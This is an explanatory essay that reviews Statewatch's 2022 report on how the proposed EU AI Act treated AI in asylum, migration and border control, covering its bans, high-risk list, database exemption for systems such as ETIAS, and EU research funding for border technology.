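# Statewatch's "A clear and present danger" and the migration gaps in the EU AI Act

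## What is the report, and what law was it responding to?

*A clear and present danger*, by Jane Kilpatrick and Chris Jones, is a report on how the European Union's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) would treat asylum, migration and border control. Statewatch, a London organisation that has produced research and journalism for civil-liberties campaigns since 1991, published it in May 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted an amended version in 2024. Kilpatrick and Jones argued that the 2021 proposal left many uses of AI at borders unregulated or too lightly regulated, and that it exempted AI in the EU's own migration databases.

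Kilpatrick was then a researcher at Statewatch and Jones was its director. Both were used to tracking EU spending. A month earlier, *At what cost?* (Jones, Kilpatrick and Maccanico, 2022) had explained to campaigners how the EU budgets for security, defence and borders. This background may be why they devoted about a quarter of their report on the draft law to research grants.

Kilpatrick and Jones wrote the report for campaigners, close to the 18 May 2022 deadline for Members of the European Parliament to submit amendments to the AI Act. On 9 May, a coalition of rights groups released its own draft amendments, Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022). Five organisations drafted them: Access Now, European Digital Rights, the Migration and Technology Monitor, PICUM (a network that works on the rights of undocumented migrants) and Statewatch. The draft amendments built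 on a general statement about the AI Act that 123 organisations had signed in November 2021 (Kilpatrick and Jones give the number as 114). According to its press release, Statewatch's *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology*, the report came out in the same week as the coalition's amendments.

The coalition wanted eight changes. It asked for bans on AI that profiles individual migrants or scores them as risks, on AI lie detectors, on forecasting used to stop people from moving, and on remote biometric identification in public places, which identifies people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily data against a database. It also wanted several other border uses added to the list of high-risk systems, the database exemption removed, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of a law) on international duties such as non-refoulement, the rule against returning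 people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. Kilpatrick and Jones describe their report as a companion to the coalition's paper and say that their recommendations largely match it. Statewatch contributed to both, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission presented the AI Act mainly as a law for the single market. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* gives the treaty article on the internal market as the Act's chief legal basis, and two of the four objectives it lists concern investment and trade. Kilpatrick and Jones conclude that rights protection had become a means to economic gain. That is a little one-sided, because the first objective is that AI systems be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights. But the market framing did shape the proposal, which works much like product-safety law and places most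 of the duties on whoever makes the product.

Its definition of AI was very wide. It covered machine learning, systems built on logical rules, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods", as long as the software produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The Commission then graded these systems by what people would use them for. Article 5 banned four practices:

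- manipulating people by subliminal techniques in ways likely to harm them;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, again where harm was likely;
- "social scoring" by public authorities, where it led to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing grave threats and tracing suspects of serious crimes.

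None of the four bans mentions migration. The ban on biometric identification covered only law enforcement, which the European Commission defined as work against crime and threats to public security, so it would not have applied to ordinary immigration control.

High-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, were lawful if their makers and operators met set duties. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list covering eight areas of life from education to the courts. Certain other systems, such as chatbots, carried only a duty of openness, meaning that people had to know they were dealing with AI. Everything else carried no binding duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, puts the vast majority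 of AI systems in this unregulated group and calls it "low-risk". Kilpatrick and Jones use "low risk" for the systems with a duty of openness, but a border system they label "low risk" may in practice have carried no duty.

Migration, asylum and border control had their own entry in Annex III, point 7. It listed four kinds of system as high-risk:

- (a) "polygraphs and similar tools", and systems that detect a person's emotional state, where a public authority is to use them;
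- (b) systems with which authorities judge whether someone who wants to enter a member state, or is already there, poses a risk, for instance to security, to health or "of irregular immigration";
- (c) systems for verifying travel documents and supporting papers, and for detecting false ones "by checking their security features";
- (d) systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints, as regards the applicant's eligibility.

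Each of these concerns a particular person or that person's documents. A tool that forecasts how many people will arrive next month, or scans a stretch of coast for boats, does not obviously fit any of them. Statewatch (2022) made the same point in a blog post accompanying the amendments, writing that systems that neither identify people nor make decisions about them "seem to have been completely overlooked".

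The Commission's exact wording also contradicts Kilpatrick and Jones on one point. They summarise entry (a) as covering systems that detect emotional state, leaving out polygraphs. Shortly afterwards, they say the list omits the analysis of "micro-gestures" or emotional reactions to judge whether an asylum seeker is credible, but the Commission's wording covered that use. Elsewhere they fairly argue that high-risk status is a conditional permission and that such tools deserve a ban.

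Like point 7, point 1 of Annex III could also apply at borders, because it covered biometric identification in general. Pingen (2021) reports that the Commission insisted all remote biometric identification counted as high-risk.

The Commission could also add a use to Annex III if the use fell within one of the eight areas and posed at least as great a risk as those already listed. It would do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. Migration forecasting tools could in principle have been added this way. The list of bans in Article 5 had no such mechanism, and Kilpatrick and Jones object that any harmful practice nobody had thought of in 2021 would stay off it.

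For a high-risk system, most of the work fell to the provider, meaning the body that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. Before a sale or first use, the provider had to:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life;
- train and test it on relevant, representative data, and examine that data for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
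- design it so that a human overseer could understand its limits, override it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security;
- put it through a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database.

Two of these requirements were weaker than they sound. Under one of the two assessment procedures in the annexes, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. The database was to be public, but the Commission exempted providers of migration and law-enforcement systems from filing the systems' instructions for use there.

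Users, which at a border means the police forces, visa offices or asylum authorities that operate the system, had far fewer duties. Kilpatrick and Jones summarise Article 29 as requiring users to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that the data they entered was relevant, and report serious incidents and malfunctions. If users had "reasons to consider" that proper use might still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they had to tell the provider and suspend use. They did not have to assess in advance how the system would affect the people subjected to it. The Commission told a workshop of law-enforcement officials in September 2021 that there would be "virtually no impact on users" in their sector.

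Kilpatrick and Jones doubt that "reasons to consider" would restrain anyone, and give the example of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Despite years of criticism from civil society and repeated warnings from its own advisory forum on rights, Frontex did not suspend its border operations in Hungary until the start of 2021, after the EU's Court of Justice had found Hungarian asylum law in breach of EU law. The case is only an analogy, since it did not involve software, but the same sort of authority would be making the judgement. The lighter duties are a problem mainly where authorities buy systems from someone else, because a public authority that builds its own system, or commissions one under its own name, counts as a provider under the Commission's definition and takes on the full set of duties.

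### Where the law stood in May 2022

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the elected Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, decide as equals. Each first settles its position on the Commission's text. Negotiators from both then work out a compromise in closed talks with the Commission, called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council hold a final vote on it.

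In May 2022 neither the Parliament nor the Council had settled its position. The Council presidency had sent national delegations a compromise text in November 2021 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). Pressure in the Council came largely from interior ministries. At the September 2021 workshop, several governments had complained that the proposal was too restrictive for the practical needs of policing. Police forces, immigration services and interior ministries also made up most of an expert group that advised the Commission on AI in home affairs, and Kilpatrick and Jones thought this gave these bodies a privileged place in the process.

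The Parliament had assigned the proposed AI Act jointly to its internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, led the work. The Parliament expected to adopt its position in November 2022, and Tudorache thought that talks with the Council could then take up to 18 months, mostly because of the dispute over facial recognition in public places. Benifei wanted to ban it, while Tudorache opposed absolute bans.

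On 20 April 2022 the two committees published a draft report with their first amendments. The coalition behind the November 2021 statement welcomed a good deal of it in Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. The draft banned AI that predicts which individuals will commit crimes and allowed the Commission to add whole new areas to Annex III. It gave people a right to complain to national authorities and seek a remedy, and it required public authorities to register the high-risk systems they used. It also gave users duties of human oversight and data quality, which suggests that Kilpatrick and Jones were right that the original duties were thin.

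Benifei and Tudorache's draft proposed no bans specific to migration, added no border uses to Annex III, and left the database exemption unchanged. It also didn't require users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, a duty the coalition considered crucial. Kilpatrick and Jones add that some exemptions in the draft would have left border uses of AI less closely controlled than other high-risk uses. So with days left before the deadline, the coalition's demands on migration would go forward only if individual members of the Parliament took them up.

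### The funding study

Kilpatrick and Jones also wanted campaigners to see who was building the technology. For the second half of the report, they went through the data on EU security research grants from 2007 to 2020 and picked out 51 projects on immigration and border control. These projects received €341 million in total, with about €181 million from the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7, 2007–13) and €160 million from its successor, Horizon 2020 (2014–20).

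| Type of recipient | Funding (€ million) | Share | Participations in projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 162.6 | 48% | 187 |
| Research institutes | 78.4 | 23% | 66 |
| Universities | 54.4 | 16% | 62 |
| Public bodies | 39.5 | 12% | 62 |
| Other | 6.2 | 2% | 6 |

The largest single recipient was a Greek research institute, KEMEA, with almost €11.4 million from 14 projects. It describes itself as the think tank of Greece's Ministry of Citizen Protection, which oversees it. The Spanish technology and defence firm Indra received the most of any company, about €8 million. The "private" companies also include two that are state-owned, Spain's Isdefe, which was second on the list, and Israel Aerospace Industries. Together, those two received about €10.4 million, or some 6% of the companies' share.

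These totals depend on what counts as a border AI project. Kilpatrick and Jones included any that involved "some element" of artificial intelligence. They give examples, such as border robots, biometric checks and automated data analysis, but they set no minimum in the report, and they count each project's whole grant however small the AI part was. AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move Database*, a separate catalogue of EU-funded border research, shows how different the projects could be. It describes AI-ARC as a platform based on AI and virtual reality for detecting anomalies at sea, and ANDROMEDA as a platform for better border surveillance through data sharing. ANDROMEDA may well have used some AI, and the Statewatch count includes the full grants for both projects.

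The recipient tables in the Statewatch report name 28 Horizon 2020 projects, worth €160 million. The European Commission (2021) counted 46 projects on managing the external border under the same programme, worth €259 million. If the two counts cover the same field, Kilpatrick and Jones treated about three-fifths of all Horizon 2020 border research as AI research, by number and by value. That is believable under a definition of AI as broad as the Commission's own. The €341 million is therefore the budget of projects that involve AI in some way, and the amount spent on AI itself must be less, perhaps much less. But the figure also leaves out whatever Frontex and national authorities spent on buying and running such systems, because it covers only research grants.

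The press release is less carefully worded. Its headline refers to over €340 million of EU spending on "border AI technology that new law fails to regulate", although some of the 51 projects were developing technology that the proposal did regulate. For example, iBorderCtrl included an automated lie detector for travellers, which would clearly have fallen under point 7(a) as a tool for border authorities.

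The breakdown by country is also weaker evidence than Kilpatrick and Jones suggest. Spain (€44.3 million), Italy (€38.3 million), Greece (€35.9 million) and France were the four largest recipients. Kilpatrick and Jones tentatively read this as a sign of enthusiasm for border technology in the southern states where many migrants arrive. They also point to Greek funding, which rose from €15.1 million under FP7 to €20.8 million under Horizon 2020, during the "migration crisis". But between the two programmes, Spain's funding fell from €34.7 million to €9.6 million and Italy's from €24.2 million to €14.2 million.

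Statewatch's broader reason for tracking research grants is better supported. The grants would have little bearing on a law about AI in use if the projects never got past prototypes. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech*, a later investigation of Horizon 2020 and its successor, concludes that the EU intends such research to be deployed. It also concludes that FP7 projects had already informed the creation of EUROSUR, the surveillance system that Frontex runs for the EU's external borders.

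## Which uses of AI at borders did the report say were missing or misclassified?

Kilpatrick and Jones sorted 25 systems into five groups and judged how the Commission's proposal would treat each one. Some of the 25, such as American surveillance towers and a Chinese airport check-in system, would never have come under EU law and were included only to illustrate the technology.

| Group | Systems | Status under the proposal, according to Kilpatrick and Jones | What they wanted |
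|---|---|---|---|
| Automated border control | 4 | 3 out of scope, 1 not high-risk | High-risk status |
| Automated assessments | 7 | 4 high-risk, 2 exempt, 1 out of scope | A ban on risk profiling; conflicting demands on phone searches |
| Emotion recognition | 2 | Both high-risk | A ban |
| Predictive analytics | 6 | 5 "low risk", 1 out of scope | High-risk status, and a ban where the aim is to stop people moving |
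| Border surveillance | 6 | All "low risk" | High-risk status |

### Automated border control

An automated gate reads the photo page of a passport, photographs the traveller's face and opens if an algorithm finds that the two match. Kilpatrick and Jones class identity checks at ordinary gates as outside the Act's scope, based on *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, a set of slides from the European Commission's home affairs department. They find the reason unclear. The reason is probably that a gate compares one face with one passport, which the traveller has handed over, whereas remote identification looks for a face in a database. Software inside the gate that checks whether the passport is genuine would still have been high-risk, as they note in their table.

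Kilpatrick and Jones objected to biometric border gates mainly because the checks also serve immigration enforcement, not because of errors. Governments present the gates as a way to shorten queues, but the United States wants biometric exit checks to find people who have overstayed their visas, and the EU's Entry/Exit System has the same aim. Kilpatrick and Jones therefore wanted all biometric identification in migration enforcement classified as high-risk.

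Kilpatrick and Jones misjudge one system in this group. In a project called Biometrics on the Move, Frontex and Portugal's border service tested "corridors" that scan the faces and fingerprints of passengers leaving the EU. Kilpatrick and Jones say the corridors might count as remote biometric identification but would not be high-risk at a border. Yet point 1 of Annex III made remote identification high-risk in general, and they themselves list it as high-risk a few pages earlier.

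### Automated assessments

Assessment tools help officials decide about individual people. The UK Home Office had a "visa streaming" algorithm that sorted applicants into green, yellow and red queues by nationality. People in the red queue waited longer and faced closer checks. Campaigners argued that the algorithm carried past bias into future decisions, and the Home Office withdrew it in August 2020 under threat of a court case. Kilpatrick and Jones class it as high-risk, along with TRESPASS, an EU research project on scoring travellers at border crossings. The profiling planned for ETIAS and the visa database is also an assessment tool, but the database exemption would have excluded it from the Act.

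Kilpatrick and Jones wanted automated risk assessment of individual migrants banned, not just classified as high-risk. Access Now and its partners give fuller reasons in the coalition's paper. They argue that these tools judge people by characteristics they cannot control, such as nationality, and that the people affected can neither see nor challenge the criteria. They conclude that no safeguard would be sufficient. Vavoula (2022), another critic of the proposal, shares the worry in *Unpacking the EU Proposal for an AI Act* that algorithms trained on past decisions will repeat their biases, but thinks the Commission "rightly" classified such assessments as high-risk.

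The report's most detailed example is from Germany, where the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software since 2017 to check where asylum seekers come from. For dialect recognition, an Arabic-speaking applicant talks for two minutes, and the software estimates how likely the speech is to belong to particular dialects. According to *Invading Refugees' Phones* (Biselli and Beckmann, 2020), a study that a German civil-rights group published to prepare lawsuits, BAMF put the error rate at 15%. The study also reports individual cases in which BAMF rejected an application mainly because of the dialect result, although other evidence supported the applicant.

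The phone searches applied to people without a valid passport, who made up 54% of first-time applicants in 2018. BAMF copied the phone's contents, and software then produced a report on the country codes of contacts and calls, web domains visited, photo locations, app login names and the languages of text messages. Kilpatrick and Jones write that the data matched the applicant's account in 98% of cases, and that BAMF spent €11.2 million on the technology between 2017 and 2019.

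Their source for both figures is Biselli and Beckmann, and the 98% is wrong. In 2018, 64% of the evaluations were unusable, 34% confirmed what the applicant had said and 2% contradicted it. *Race, Borders, and Digital Technology* (2020), a submission to the UN by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the group behind the lawsuits, gives the corresponding figures for 2019 as 58%, 40% and 2%. About a quarter of attempts had already failed for technical reasons. The mistake is understandable because Biselli and Beckmann say in their opening summary that all the results without a contradiction confirmed the applicant's account. Among the usable results, about 95% confirmed it. The €11.2 million was the interior ministry's December 2018 estimate of what the system would have cost by the end of 2019.

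The correct figures make the searches look worse. BAMF successfully read 21,505 phones in 2018 and 2019 and found signs of a false statement in about 118 cases. The searches may have deterred some people from lying, though anyone could avoid one by claiming not to own a phone. Some of the software's reports were also unreliable. It classified 75% of the incoming messages on one Iraqi man's phone as modern Greek, and some of the rest as Japanese, Esperanto and Finnish.

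German courts have since stopped the routine searches. A Berlin court ruled in June 2021 that BAMF had demanded an Afghan woman's phone too early in her application. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed in February 2023 that searches at the start of the asylum procedure were illegal, as the Digital Freedom Fund's *Extraction of asylum seeker mobile data in Germany* recounts. In 2022, BAMF's plans still included the dialect software.

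Kilpatrick and Jones contradict themselves about both tools. They classify dialect recognition as high-risk in their table but as out of scope in their summary of recommendations. The table is right, at least on the European Commission's reading, since its slides list dialect recognition as an example under point 7(d), which covers help with examining asylum applications.

Kilpatrick and Jones are too definite in saying that phone analysis was out of scope. The slides leave open whether tools for analysing an irregular migrant's media would be high-risk, and point 7(d) might also have covered them, because BAMF used the results in asylum cases. Kilpatrick and Jones then ask for high-risk status for phone analysis in one place and for a ban in another. The coalition's paper asks only for high-risk status for phone analysis, but one section treats dialect recognition as a case for a ban and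 a later section treats it as a case for high-risk status. These inconsistencies would have made it hard for a campaigner using both documents to tell a member of the Parliament what the groups wanted.

### Emotion recognition

iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed a lie detector for travellers. An animated figure on a screen asks the traveller questions before the journey. Software analyses small facial movements during the answers and estimates the probability that the traveller is lying, and border guards can use the result to decide whom to check more closely.

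Kilpatrick and Jones correctly class lie-detection software as high-risk. They argue for a ban because the software may misread people from other cultures or people whose trauma affects their memory and speech, and because the science behind it is unsound. The evidence on accuracy supports them. Vavoula cites a reported accuracy of 73–75% for one system, which accused a journalist from The Intercept of lying in four of 16 answers when she tested it.

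Even the reported accuracy would be far too low for a border, where most people tell the truth. Suppose one traveller in 100 lies, and the system correctly judges 75% of liars and 75% of truthful people. Out of 10,000 travellers, it would flag 75 liars and 2,475 truthful people.

It is less clear that anyone was about to use it. Kilpatrick and Jones say that pilots at airports in Hungary, Greece and Latvia flagged certain people for questioning by border officers. But the coalition's paper describes a system for land borders, and Vavoula notes that it never ran "for real" during the border tests. In its slides, the European Commission calls the whole category of emotion recognition hypothetical and says iBorderCtrl was "not applied in practice". Kilpatrick and Jones also report that Frontex was looking into a similar American system, AVATAR. The coalition quotes Frontex saying that the performance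 of such systems "becomes dubious" because of the risk of bias.

Kilpatrick and Jones still had some reason to worry about lie detectors at borders. A redacted plan from the iBorderCtrl consortium discussed how to "foster such legal reforms" as the detectors would need. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the release of general ethical and legal assessments of the technology, but let the EU's research agency withhold those on iBorderCtrl itself. Vavoula found this disappointing because the project's results might have strengthened the case for a ban. A ban was less urgent if no border authority relied on these tools, but it would also have done little to disrupt the authorities' work.

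### Forecasting and surveillance

Eleven of the 25 systems are labelled "low risk", all of them tools for forecasting or surveillance. The main forecasting example is a model from the EU's asylum agency, then called EASO. It combined information about countries of origin and transit, social media posts, arrivals at the external borders and the outcomes of past asylum claims to predict the number of applications a month ahead. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected to EASO's collection of social media data, partly because it put people under surveillance merely for being possible migrants. According to Vavoula, the agency and the Commission went on to announce a model for forecasting asylum flows in February 2022.

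Centaur, a surveillance system for refugee camps on five Greek islands, works on a much smaller scale. Cameras and motion sensors monitor each camp, an algorithm flags possible threats such as weapons or unusual behaviour, and a control centre in Athens responds. Greece's data protection authority began investigating the system in March 2022. ROBORDER, an EU research project that received almost €8 million and ended in August 2021, aimed to patrol borders with a swarm of robots in the air, on land and at sea.

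Kilpatrick and Jones are probably right that the proposal did not regulate most of these systems. This is less certain for Centaur. If its algorithm marks a particular person in the camp as a security threat, it seems to be making the kind of individual risk assessment covered by point 7(b).

The label "low risk" is also misleading, since the proposed Act would usually have imposed no duties for a forecasting model or a drone. The Commission's home affairs department used the term just as loosely. A table in its slides lists chatbots as "low-risk" migration systems, alongside tools for rating the risks of travel routes, allocating staff according to expected crossings, and "situational awareness", meaning a current picture of what is happening at the border.

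In its slides, the Commission explains why it considers each of these tools low-risk, nearly always by describing what happens if the tool fails. A bad forecast of border crossings, for example, means that "resources are wrongly allocated". The Commission doesn't discuss what an accurate forecast might do to the people crossing.

Kilpatrick and Jones mainly argue that the proposal regulated tools that judge a particular person, but a tool can harm people without identifying them. If software predicts which stretch of coast boats will head for, or a drone finds a boat at sea, the authorities can send a patrol to turn it back before anyone aboard can ask for asylum. This may breach non-refoulement, but because no one has made a decision about any individual, there is no file to correct and nothing to appeal against. The coalition adds that surveillance of known routes can push people onto more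 dangerous ones. Molnar (2022) makes the same case about interdiction at sea in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, but Molnar belonged to the coalition and so is not an independent source.

The evidence is better for surveillance than for forecasting. Kilpatrick and Jones describe drones that spot boats in distress in the Mediterranean, whose locations then reach the Libyan coast guard. They give no case in which a forecast led to a pushback, and EASO's model is a weak example because a patrol can't use an estimate of next month's asylum applications to decide where to go. They also write that surveillance towers on the US–Mexico border have led to more deaths, but their evidence is a correlation that a lawyer mentioned in a newspaper.

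One good reply to the argument is that forecasts help governments prepare beds, staff and rescue ships. Vavoula cites research on this use but still counts the omission of forecasting from Annex III as a flaw. The coalition acknowledges this use indirectly when it warns that wrong forecasts would leave countries unprepared to receive people. Another good reply is that a ban that depends on the purpose would be hard to enforce, because the same prediction can go to a reception office and to a patrol commander.

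Meeting the high-risk requirements also takes time and money, and the proposal defines AI so widely that a provider's duties could apply to a fairly simple statistical model. The Commission said it wanted to reduce the administrative burden on home affairs authorities so as not to "hamper innovation". Kilpatrick and Jones don't discuss this burden, and in their summary they ask for high-risk status for every AI system that forms part of border control and management, which would include a lot of harmless software.

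A more serious problem is that high-risk status would have done little to prevent pushbacks. Most of the duties are meant to make a system accurate and reliable, and a more accurate drone would help a border force find boats to turn back. A high-risk system's automatic logs might help prove afterwards what a border force knew. Kilpatrick and Jones also expected high-risk status to bring an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but the 2021 proposal contained no such duty, and the coalition had to ask for it in a separate paper. Their proposed ban on forecasting to prevent movement suits the harm better, but they didn't ask for an equivalent ban on surveillance, even though they had stronger evidence that surveillance caused harm.

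Vavoula found two more gaps in Annex III that Kilpatrick and Jones do not mention. Point 7 covered only tools for public authorities, although private companies were taking on some border work, such as running camps on the Greek islands. The Council had begun to correct this in November 2021. Vavoula also wanted chatbots that advise applicants to be classed as high-risk, because they can give biased answers. According to the Commission's slides, an applicant whom a chatbot misinforms will "only" be disappointed and have to correct the application. That seems to understate the harm, because a mistake in an asylum claim can damage the applicant's credibility. But Vavoula is wrong to say that chatbots fell outside the Act altogether, since the proposal already required that people know when they are talking to a machine.

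### The wording of the bans

Kilpatrick and Jones also criticised the bans in Article 5 more generally. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covered only vulnerability due to age or disability, and they wanted to add other sources, including ethnic origin, poverty and migration status. They thought the ban on social scoring would miss asylum cases because it applied mainly when an authority used data from one setting to treat someone badly in another, whereas an asylum office would score people using data it had collected for that purpose. The ban also covered unjustified or disproportionate treatment, but they doubted that anyone could say what this meant.

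They objected that the ban on remote biometric identification left out border authorities and covered only live identification, so even the police could have run recorded footage through the same software later. The coalition's paper gives the example of Como in northern Italy, which put facial recognition cameras near its railway station after migrants stopped at the Swiss border had sheltered in a nearby park. The city wanted the cameras for both migration control and public safety, so it is hard to say whether the ban would have applied. Italy's data protection authority ordered the city to suspend the system in 2020, under laws that already existed.

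The report's last complaint, that the Commission could not extend the list of bans by delegated act, is weaker than the others. The EU treaties allow delegated acts only for the non-essential parts of a law, and a decision to outlaw a whole practice would be hard to call non-essential. The Parliament and the Council could still add a ban by amending the Act, which is slower but leaves the choice with them.

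## How did the exemption for EU databases work, and what became of it?

The Commission's proposal classed software used to assess whether a traveller posed a security or immigration risk as high-risk. But Article 83 exempted AI in the EU's own migration and policing databases, six of which the Commission listed in an annex. Two of these, ETIAS and the visa database, were due to start carrying out automated assessments of this kind.

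| Database | What it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Alerts on wanted or missing people, stolen property and people barred from entry | Running since 1995 |
| Eurodac | Fingerprints and other data of asylum seekers and irregular migrants | Running since 2003 |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Applications for short-stay visas | Running since 2011 |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Entries and exits of non-EU visitors on short stays | Running since October 2025 |
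| ETIAS | Applications from travellers who need no visa | Launch planned for the last quarter of 2026 |
| ECRIS-TCN | Which member states hold a criminal record on a non-EU citizen | Still in preparation in 2025 |

The annex also covered the components that link the databases. Kilpatrick and Jones point out that two of these might count as AI themselves: a shared service that matches fingerprints and faces, and a tool that detects people who appear under more than one identity.

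### The wording of Article 83

Under the Commission's wording of Article 83(1), the Act would "not apply" to an AI system that formed part of one of these databases and was on the market or in service before a set date. The exemption would end only if the EU replaced or amended the law behind the database and this led to "a significant change in the design or intended purpose" of the AI system. Those who regularly evaluated each database would have to take the Act's requirements into account "where applicable", but the exempt systems would not have to meet them. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, shows this wording beside the Parliament's later changes.

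Other high-risk systems already in use when the Act began to apply were also exempt under Article 83(2) until their design or purpose changed significantly. The exemption for the databases was broader, because their operators had an extra year to bring systems into service and a change ended the exemption only if it followed from new legislation. Frontex could apparently have reworked an algorithm inside ETIAS and kept the exemption, as long as the law on ETIAS stayed the same.

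Kilpatrick and Jones get the cut-off date wrong. They write that the exemption covered systems on the market a year before the Act entered into force. The Commission set the cut-off at 12 months after the Act began to apply, and the Act was to apply 24 months after it entered into force, as EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) notes. (The EDPB is the board of national data protection authorities, and the EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor.) The cut-off was therefore three years after entry into force, four years later than they state.

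The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. By Statewatch's account, the exemption would have covered systems in use by August 2023, when neither the EES nor ETIAS was running. Under the Commission's wording, the cutoff would have been August 2027. Statewatch's mistake about the date therefore undercuts its own warning that the exemption would cover ETIAS. The warning was sound, and the clause was much wider than Statewatch told campaigners.

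"A clear and present danger" overstates the exemption's effect when it says that the data of hundreds of millions of foreigners would be exposed to practices that would "otherwise be prohibited". None of the four bans in Article 5 covered risk assessment at borders. Without the exemption, the profiling in ETIAS and VIS would have been high-risk, and so lawful under certain conditions. It would have been prohibited only if the EU had also adopted the ban that the coalition wanted. Still, the exemption in Article 83 applied to the whole Act, including Article 5, so any database component that did fall under a ban could have escaped it.

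### An application through ETIAS

Suppose a 24-year-old waiter from Brazil wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon. Brazilians need no visa for a short visit, so he applies through ETIAS. The 2018 regulation that created the system requires him to enter his name, date of birth, nationality, passport details, address, education, occupation and the country where he will stay first. He also answers questions about criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country.

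The ETIAS central system checks the applicant's answers against the other EU databases, Europol and Interpol data, and a watchlist of suspects. It also applies the screening rules, which the regulation defines as an algorithm for profiling. The algorithm searches for risk indicators, combinations of traits that the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex has linked to a security, health or irregular-migration risk.

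Kilpatrick and Jones list the traits as age range, nationality, country and city of residence, destination, purpose of travel and occupation. This list combines the indicators for ETIAS and VIS. Destination and purpose of travel apply only to visa applicants. The ETIAS regulation also allows sex and level of education, but it forbids indicators based solely on age or sex and any that reveal traits such as ethnic origin or religion.

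An indicator might combine men aged 18 to 25, a particular Brazilian city and restaurant work, if earlier visitors of that description had often overstayed. If the waiter matches no indicator and the other checks find no problem, the system grants the authorisation automatically. If he matches, staff at the Central Unit check that the match is correct and pass his file to the national unit of the responsible country. An official there must assess him individually, and can ask for more documents or an interview. The official may not refuse him because of the match alone, and the waiter can appeal against a refusal.

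The algorithm can approve him but can't reject him. Kilpatrick and Jones reply that a first impression from software can influence the official who decides. That seems plausible, although they offer no evidence from ETIAS, which had not started. They also worry about bias in the data behind the indicators, which includes past applications and statistics on overstays and refusals of entry. If officials refuse flagged waiters more often, the next statistics will make waiters look riskier, even if none of them would have overstayed.

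Without the exemption, the screening rules would have fallen under point 7(b) of Annex III if they counted as AI, and their provider would have had all the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Some of these duties overlap with the ETIAS regulation, which already requires logs and a human decision after a match. The Central Unit must also assess its indicators before and after using them, and an independent board advises on their effects on fundamental rights.

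The exemption would have removed other duties, including the Act's bias checks, technical documentation, conformity assessment and public registration. Losing the conformity assessment would have mattered little, because the provider of this kind of system would have checked its own compliance. The loss of supervision mattered more, because the Commission had made the EDPS the supervisor of EU bodies under the Act, with power to fine them up to €500,000 for breaking the high-risk rules on data and bias, and up to €250,000 for breaking the others. With the exemption, the EDPS could still have examined ETIAS under data protection law, but not under the AI Act.

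### Do the screening rules count as AI?

The Commission's 2021 definition of AI almost certainly covered the ETIAS screening rules, because it included logical rules and statistical methods, and the screening rules use both. The final Act's definition is narrower. It requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

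The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. A program that compares a form with a list of traits written by officials closely resembles this. But hand-written rules don't necessarily put a program outside the definition. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, because these systems drew conclusions from knowledge that people had encoded. An annex to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI.

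Whether the screening counts as AI depends largely on where the indicators come from. Kilpatrick and Jones describe data-mining tools that go through past applications and statistics to generate the rules, but say that people also take part in the analysis. The screening rules are probably not AI if officials read the statistics and write the indicators themselves. If machine learning finds the combinations, that tool is AI, and there is a much stronger case for treating the whole process as one AI system.

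Frontex could still argue that the two steps are separate. The tool that finds the patterns would then be AI but would not assess any particular person, while the program that assesses the waiter would only be checking a list. Neither would clearly be high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. If the screening rules are not AI, the Act would not apply to them under any version of the database clause.

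The shared matching service would almost certainly count as AI, because modern face matching relies on machine learning. Whether it is high-risk is less clear, because the final list covers only "remote" biometric identification, and a traveller who gives fingerprints to a border guard is there in person.

### The Commission's reason and the objections

The Commission explained the exemption in a presentation to its expert group on home affairs in September 2021. Kilpatrick and Jones quote one of its aims as ensuring that work on the large-scale databases was "not delayed". This concern had some basis, because the EU was building the EES and ETIAS while rewriting the rules for VIS, and the databases had to work together. New requirements partway through could have forced changes to contracts and designs.

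Fear of delay is a reason for a transition period, but the Commission had proposed an exemption with no end date. The exemption also covered SIS, VIS and Eurodac, which had been running for years. The delays happened anyway. In 2021 the EU expected to open the EES in 2022, but it opened in October 2025, before any of the Act's high-risk duties applied.

The coalition wanted the exemption deleted so that AI in the databases would have the same safeguards as AI elsewhere. The exemption also conflicted with Vavoula's view that the Commission had been right to classify individual risk assessment as high-risk, because it removed that status from the EU's own profiling systems.

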